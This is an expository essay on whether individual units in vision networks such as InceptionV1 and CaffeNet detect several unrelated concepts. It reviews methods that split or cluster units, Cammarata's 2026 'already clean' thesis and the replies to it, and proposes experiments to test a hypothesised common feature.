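Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, went further and built the separated parts into the network. Their method starts from class labels. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class score in at least 75% of the class's training photographs. If a channel is relevant to two classes, they average the contributions it receives from the layer below, separately for each class, and calculate the cosine between the two averages. They call the channel polysemantic if the cosine is below 0.5.

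Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 was relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", two classes with a cosine similarity of 0.47. It would not have qualified at a threshold of 0.45. Hesse and colleagues chose 0.5 by hand, after checking that nearly all pairs of classes below it had names with distant meanings in WordNet, the electronic dictionary that ImageNet uses. This check is valid only if things with unrelated names have unrelated features, which is in doubt for satellite dishes and sombreros.

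To split the channel, they divided its inputs into those that mattered mainly for clocks, those that mattered mainly for cauliflower, and the rest. If A, B and C are the weighted sums of these three groups, the original activation before any constant is A + B + C. The clock channel calculates A + C and the cauliflower channel B + C. A residual channel calculates C, which the network subtracts so that it doesn't count twice:

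(A + C) + (B + C) − C = A + B + C.

They applied this to every channel in the layer that met their definition and tested the results on validation photographs. A new channel averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on photographs of its own class, and −9% or −21% on photographs of the other class. The residual averaged about 0%. The two new channels minus the residual should give 100% by the formula, but these figures give 105% and 104%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

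The separation is clear but unsurprising, because the method first selected channels whose two classes used different inputs and then assigned those inputs to different channels. The method also depends on labels, which seriously limits its use on units like those described in 2016. ImageNet has no class for human faces, so the method could not identify faces as one of the concepts in unit 22.

### Letting the data choose the number

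*DUNE*, by some of the same researchers, needs no labels and can split a unit into more than two parts. It clusters the contributions with HDBSCAN, which groups dense regions of points and leaves out isolated ones. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it can find just one.

Each cluster becomes a subunit, and the method divides every weight of the original unit among the subunits. Suppose a unit has subunits for dogs, violins and oceans, and a weight of 6 for some input. If the input matters mainly for oceans, the ocean subunit gets all 6. If it matters about equally for dogs and violins but much less for oceans, the dog and violin subunits get 3 each. If no subunit or pair clearly stands out, all three get 2. The shares always add up to the original weight, so for every image, the subunits' activations before any later step add up to the original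 unit's activation.

The main test used DINOv2, a vision network that divides each image into small patches. A coherence score for the images that most excite a unit rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. Splitting the weights at random gave 35.7, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more units. Another test measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. The average correlation rose from about 0.10 to 0.34, which still leaves most of the variation in a typical subunit's activation unexplained.

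The number of subunits per unit ranges from one to eight in the published examples. Unit 28 has two, and unit 286 has four. In one setting, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 units, or 88%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that all of those units are polysemantic.

The researchers controlled the average number of subunits per unit indirectly, so that they could fairly compare *DUNE* with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features. They adjusted the minimum cluster size or the number of patches until the total number of subunits was close to a chosen multiple (usually eight) of the number of units. With a minimum cluster size of 1,000, units had about four subunits on average when 60,000 patches were used per unit, and about eight when 400,000 were used.

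The dataset had about 2.6 million patches, two chosen at random from each training image, so the two cut-offs correspond to roughly 2% and 16% of all patches. As with the ostrich unit, including weaker activations increases the number of apparent concepts. The differences between units still come from the data, so a unit with eight subunits probably responds to a greater variety of things than a unit with one, but neither number is an absolute count.

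The subunits are useful even if their number is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers applied *DUNE* to a model that describes images in words, identified the subunits that made the model more likely to confirm that an object such as a cake was present, and set them to zero. This removed the object from 69% of the descriptions and preserved 56% of the other objects. Setting the original units to zero instead removed the object from only 19% of the descriptions and preserved 78% of the other objects.

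### An index calibrated against chance

A different way to decide whether clusters are real is to compare them with what chance would produce. Gupta and Kumar did this with their polysemanticity index. They tried two to five clusters for each channel's top 50 patches and kept the number with the highest silhouette score, which for each point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here *a* is the point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also uses this score to choose how many clusters to divide a unit's top patches into.

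A high silhouette score doesn't prove that there are separate groups. Splitting evenly spaced points on a line into two halves gives an average score of about 0.63, even though there is no gap between the halves. The score also can't be calculated for a single cluster, so it can help choose between two and three clusters but not between one and two.

The index combines the silhouette score S with the scores for matching class labels, Q, and for fitting one phrase clearly, D. For each, Gupta and Kumar calculated 20 values from randomized data. They then subtracted the mean μ of those values, divided by their standard deviation σ, and converted the result z to a number between 0 and 1:

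z = (S − μ)/σ, Ŝ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score at the chance level gives z = 0 and therefore Ŝ = 0.5. The index is the product of the three converted scores, so its chance level is 0.5³, or 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar don't set a threshold above which a channel counts as polysemantic, so the index can't be used to find what share of channels are polysemantic. They report a figure of 0.987 for the last group of layers in ResNet-50, which is the probability that a randomly chosen channel scores higher than a randomly chosen result from randomized data. A channel can score higher than randomized data without representing unrelated concepts. For example, a dog detector might have slightly different clusters for different breeds, which would match the class labels well.

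The calibration is also less reliable than it seems. For the silhouette score, the randomized data are only a rotated copy of the real data, so the score should distinguish the two no better than chance. Yet Gupta and Kumar report a perfect 1.000 for it in the last group of layers. Either the program differed from the paper's description, or tiny numerical differences produced the result.

The ranking of channels is unstable too. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only about 0.42 with the original. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave values of D that correlated 0.21 with the old ones.

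Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the image patch that activated each channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation slightly, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it significantly. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to patches from either cluster, so the drop is a problem for their interpretation unless the surrounding image strongly affects the activation.

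### Separate inputs and separate concepts

In most of these methods, the researchers influence the number of concepts through a setting:

| Method | What it groups | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | layer codes on a t-SNE map | fixed at 10 |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | layer codes of 100 photographs | a distance threshold |
| Dreyer and colleagues | contributions for 100 photographs | fixed at 2 in the main tests |
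| Hesse and colleagues | average contributions for each class | two classes at a time, if their cosine is below 0.5 |
| *DUNE* | contributions for thousands of patches | density, with settings adjusted to reach a chosen average |
| Gupta and Kumar | CLIP codes of 50 patches | the best silhouette score from 2 to 5 |

A network whose units have been divided by *DUNE* classifies images exactly as before, but so would one whose weights were divided randomly, as long as the shares add up to the original weights. Unchanged accuracy therefore helps anyone who wants to use the subunits, but it isn't evidence that they match the network's concepts. The subunits are also much more coherent than randomly split ones, which is better evidence because it shows that different kinds of image excite the original unit through different inputs.

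Different inputs can still belong to one concept. A method that clusters contributions would probably split the dog-head detector in InceptionV1 into two subunits, one for each of its mirrored pathways, although both detect dog heads.

The method can also make the opposite error and find one cluster where there are two concepts. If a channel in the layer below already responds to both cats and cars, it can pass both on to the next unit through the same weight, and the contributions for a cat and a car would then look alike. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that future work cluster contributions from more than one layer, which might reveal such mixtures.

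One could apply the same approach to unit 22 of fc6, whose inputs come from conv5. If turtles and trucks excited the unit through the same conv5 channels, it would be more likely that the unit responds to a feature they share, such as a round outline, though those channels might be polysemantic themselves. If turtles and trucks excited it through different channels, the unit could still be combining several detectors of round shapes.

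## Unrelated concepts or an overlooked common feature?

The usual argument that a unit like unit 22 of fc6 detects several concepts runs as follows:

1. The images that strongly excite the unit look unrelated to people.
2. Nobody has found a common feature that explains why they all excite it.
3. So the unit detects several concepts.

The first premise is usually easy to confirm, but it depends as much on how people group images as on the unit. People tend to group photographs by what the objects are or what they are for. Training on the labels pushes the class units towards similar groups, but a hidden unit can be useful even if it only separates pointed things from round ones.

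The second premise can be true at first and later become false. Zeiler and Fergus saw little in common among the patches that activated one channel until they noticed the grass in the background.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people would probably have found a common feature had there been one. Suppose they can name one for 50% of the units that really have one, and also for 40% of the units that don't, because almost any nine photographs have something in common. Then either result is weak evidence. Naming a feature favours the view that it exists by only 1.25 to 1 (0.5/0.4), and failing to name one favours several concepts by only 1.2 to 1 (0.6/0.5).

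Now suppose the proposed feature must also predict the unit's response to new images, and that this requirement reduces the 40% to 5% without changing the success rate in genuine cases. Success then favours a common feature by 10 to 1, and failure favours several concepts by 1.9 to 1.

These percentages are invented, but false successes are a real risk. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis at the time found regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. Several methods for interpreting neural networks similarly produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the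 explanation "cats and cars" also needs this test.

### Sleek cats, sleek cars and logical formulas

Olah and colleagues argued that unit 55 of InceptionV1 detects cats and cars separately because the pictures synthesized for it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A thought experiment is a better argument. Cats and cars could both count as sleek, but if the unit detects sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, which are sleek too. If it doesn't, sleekness is the wrong explanation. ImageNet has classes for both animals, so this is easy to check.

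The thought experiment rightly requires a common feature to apply to things outside the original list. However, it eliminates only one candidate at a time, and sleekness is an unusually weak one. The unit could also respond only when two properties occur together. If it calculated max(0, sleekness + shininess − 1), a snake with a sleekness of 1 and a shininess of 0 would give zero, even though the unit's output depends partly on sleekness.

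*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) is the main early source of evidence about more than a single unit. It extended Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a unit is highly active with regions that people have labelled. The extension allowed a description to combine several labels with AND, OR and NOT instead of using only one.

A formula that combines concepts can score higher than a single label. Suppose a unit is active over an area of 100, half on cats and half on cars, and the dataset contains an area of 200 of each. For "cat", the overlap is 50 and the two regions together cover 250, so the ratio is 0.2. The ratio for "car" is the same. For "cat OR car", the overlap is 100 and the two regions together cover 400, so the ratio rises to 0.25.

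Mu and Andreas applied this to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognizes places. Their program started with the best single labels and kept extending the most successful formulas. Allowing formulas of up to ten labels instead of one raised the average ratio from 0.059 to 0.099. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% combined concepts meaningfully, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". The other 31% combined unrelated concepts, as in "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

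So a unit that needs an OR in its description often still detects related things. But the 31% doesn't measure how many units lack a common feature. The labels covered scenes, objects, parts and colours, not shapes, so a detector of V shapes could well be described as "cat OR car". The judgement can also err the other way, since people see at once how skyscrapers and lighthouses are related, but the network may have learned them separately. The formulas also fitted the units' active regions poorly, with an average ratio below 0.1.

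### V shapes and head-on poses

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks unit 55 had a common feature. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the standard examples of polysemantic units and superposition in vision were errors, including the ones he helped make famous.

Cammarata now considers unit 55 a detector of V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), has the fullest list of what excites the unit, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. He also examined the unit's negative pole, the images that push its weighted sum furthest below zero (the network replaces negative sums with zero). These images show round faces, balls and wheels.

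The flames and the water are the most valuable items on the list because they are neither animals nor vehicles. A V detector should respond to them, but there is no obvious reason why a unit that detected cats and cars separately would. The strength of this evidence depends on how much they excite the unit compared with a cat's face, and on whether Cammarata thought of V shapes before or after seeing the flames and water.

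The negative pole adds some support for a common feature. If round things consistently inhibit a unit, it may well measure one property that runs from round to pointed, since "pointed" has a natural opposite and "cats and cars" does not. But the unit could also receive negative weights from detectors of round things just because the objects most easily confused with cats or cars happen to be round.

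Any V-shape explanation has to account for the whiskers. According to Leiphone, Cammarata thinks that gradient ascent took shortcuts, because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that parts of them end up in the picture. He got clearer pictures by adjusting the regularizer to keep the ascent closer to the activations that real images produce. This explanation seems incomplete. If the ascent added whiskers, they probably raised the activation, but whiskers would do little to activate a unit that measured only the angle of an outline. Perhaps some of the unit's input comes from channels that detect cats' faces, since a cat's face is a good sign of a V shape in these photographs. "V shape" would then describe most of what activates the unit, but not exactly what it computes. The cat legs on Olah and colleagues' list may be harder to explain this way.

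The other example is the circuit in which a car signal enters several dog units. The old interpretation was that the network stored the car signal in a combination of dog units so that a later unit could recover it. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination", and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. Without a later unit that recovers the car signal, the circuit is no longer evidence of superposition.

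Software agents tested what the dog units do instead by tracing gradients through the circuit and cutting connections to see what changed. Leiphone reports that the units detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical from left to right. Their synthesized pictures showed dogs because ImageNet has many more photographs of dogs than of cars, so the ascent ended up in the dogs' basin of attraction. The "facing forwards" signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs.

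The two readings predict different things for a photograph with both a car and a dog. Suppose one unit detects the head-on pose and two others detect cars and dogs. Later units can calculate

front of car = max(0, car + pose − 1) and front of dog = max(0, dog + pose − 1).

If both objects face the camera, all three inputs are 1 and both results are 1. But in the earlier example of superposition, a dog and a car together made the next layer fail to detect the dog. Cutting connections also gives better evidence than looking at synthesized pictures, although a search that finds nothing that uses the combination may have missed something that does.

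### Recursive generalization

Cammarata doesn't claim that every unit has one common feature. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a unit's range of responses grows during training as new responses develop from earlier ones. In his example from a language model, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

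The inputs that excite a unit like this have no single feature in common. If one image has properties A and B, a second has B and C, and a third has C and D, each shares a property with the next, but the first and third share none. The unit is polysemantic according to the main text of *Zoom In*, because "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the step that connects them. Recursive generalization is therefore a third answer to the question raised in 2016, which was whether such a unit responds to several unrelated concepts or to one overlooked common feature.

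If a network uses superposition, it can combine any features that rarely appear together, so knowing that a unit responds to cats hardly helps predict what else activates it. If units instead acquire new responses by recursive generalization, those responses should be close to ones they already had.

Leiphone illustrates the idea with a unit that begins with rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A similar path might explain why channel 2 of conv5 responded to both dog faces and a flowered blanket in 2015, if enough training photographs showed dogs in meadows. But a path between two pictures is even easier to invent than a common feature, because every step can use a different property.

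The order of the steps makes the idea testable. A unit should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and saved copies of the network from different stages of training can show whether it did. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds in every case where he has watched units develop. A useful control would be to ask people for a path between images from two different units. If these paths were as convincing as those within a single unit, a plausible path would not be evidence for the idea, and only the order would be.

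### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata blames the mixing of concepts in InceptionV1 on its architecture rather than on a shortage of units. He writes that design problems made its later layers "overflow" and that weak interpretability tools made them look even less coherent. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. After he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer were easily interpretable. If a shortage of units caused the mixing, the retrained network should have had the same problem.

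He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader units, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but these units did not combine unrelated things.

This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size can do without illegible units, so a shortage of units didn't force InceptionV1 to have them. It is weaker evidence about what the original units detected, because the improvements could have removed real mixtures rather than just making hidden patterns easier to see. Cammarata acknowledges that the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it. He followed the least legible units he could find in the retrained network and concluded that they were spreading into "reasonable, adjacent territory". That bears more directly on the original units than the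 99% does, but it relies more on judgement.

CaffeNet is older than InceptionV1 and has large fully connected layers, where the amalgam units reported in 2016 appeared. Improvements to InceptionV1 can't show why those units responded as they did.

According to Leiphone, Cammarata also reduced mixed3b from 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. No connections bypass this layer, so all the information had to pass through the ten units. Each unit still had a clear theme. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two detected circular shapes.

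The result seems to count against superposition, though the theory doesn't clearly predict mixtures in this layer. Superposition works for features that rarely appear together, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Narrowing a late layer would be a fairer test, because features there, such as particular animals, are much rarer. The smaller versions of the whole network come closer to that test.

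### Language models and the replies to the essay

Most of the newer evidence concerns language models. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles (the positive or negative side of a unit) have one main role and another 7% have two related ones. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues found that most units in a newer Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". Shone and Dunlap examined what units add to a model's output and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This leaves open how often a unit contributes different concepts on different occasions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running total that layers pass along and add to, but not in the units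 themselves, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. inneratom-ai (2026) replied more critically in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token (a word or part of one), but the number of units needed increased, from about 14,000 to 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. This makes a whole model harder to understand, but it doesn't show that any one unit mixes concepts.

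The essay's best-known critics are also discussing whole models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes several of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

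Hilton could be right even if every unit had a clear description, because descriptions of single units don't explain what thousands of them do together. Cammarata seems to accept this. He replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of units matter. Potts's objection is more relevant to unit 55. The essay is presented as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis, so the V shape needs the same kind of test as sleekness.

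### Testing a proposed feature

The most direct test uses new images that separate the proposed feature from the objects that suggested it. For unit 55, the two explanations make these predictions:

| Image | If the unit detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| cat with a pointed face | high | high |
| open scissors | high | low |
| cat with its face edited to look round | low | high |
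| ball | low | low |

Only the two middle rows matter, and ordinary collections contain few images of that kind, so a researcher has to look for them or make them. Photographs are better than line drawings because a drawn V has no texture, and a low response to it might only mean that the network has seldom processed images without texture.

The results may well fall between the two explanations. If the pointed cat gives an activation of 10, the scissors 6 and the round cat 4, the shape and the cat each contribute something, and neither explanation is right by itself. A clear result is possible, though. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to curves at high activations and to similar shapes, such as edges and angles, at low ones, so any second function must be rare.

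The incoming weights show how the unit computes its response. A V detector needs edges that slant one way on the left of its input and the other way on the right, whatever object they belong to. Strong weights from one channel for cats' eyes and another for headlights would suggest separate detectors. A weight from a channel for whole cat faces would be ambiguous, because that channel carries information about both the animal and its outline. To find out which matters, one could hold the channel at its average activation and see whether pointed cats still excite the unit.

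The outgoing weights are informative because they are the same for every image. If w is the weight from unit 55 to a unit in the next layer, unit 55 contributes w·a(x) to that unit, whether a cat or a car produced the activation a(x). A unit that mixes cats and cars therefore supports both whenever it is active, and other units have to cancel the wrong one. A V detector should also support the "fireboat" class and help distinguish a pointed sports car from a flat-fronted minivan. Researchers can measure these effects by setting the unit to zero and recording how each class score changes.

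How later layers use a unit's output can also suggest a feature that nobody had considered. Shone and Dunlap's unit responded to two topics that looked unrelated until the researchers saw that both lead to the name "John". Testing the unit on new texts about other people called John could then show whether it detects this link to the name or responds only to those two topics.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a goggle-like outline for unit 22 in 2016. Like the V shape, it is a hypothesis about a common feature, but it has less support so far. The photographs of bells, heads and wheels helped suggest the outline, so they can't also confirm it, and there is no further evidence like the flames and jets of water that support the V shape.

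ImageNet's validation set includes wall clocks and plates, so it offers an easy first check of whether a round outline is enough to excite unit 22. If it is, many of those photographs should rank high. If they don't, a round outline isn't enough, just as sleekness wouldn't be enough to excite unit 55 if snakes and ferrets failed to do so. A more careful test would use real goggles without a diver, turtles with the edge of the shell out of view, and trucks with their wheels covered.

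The unit could also have developed through recursive generalization, starting with underwater scenes, then spreading from turtles to divers and from divers' faces to faces in general. The trucks would still need a separate link, perhaps through headlights that resemble goggles. Testing copies of CaffeNet saved during training would show whether the unit responded to divers before it responded to other people.
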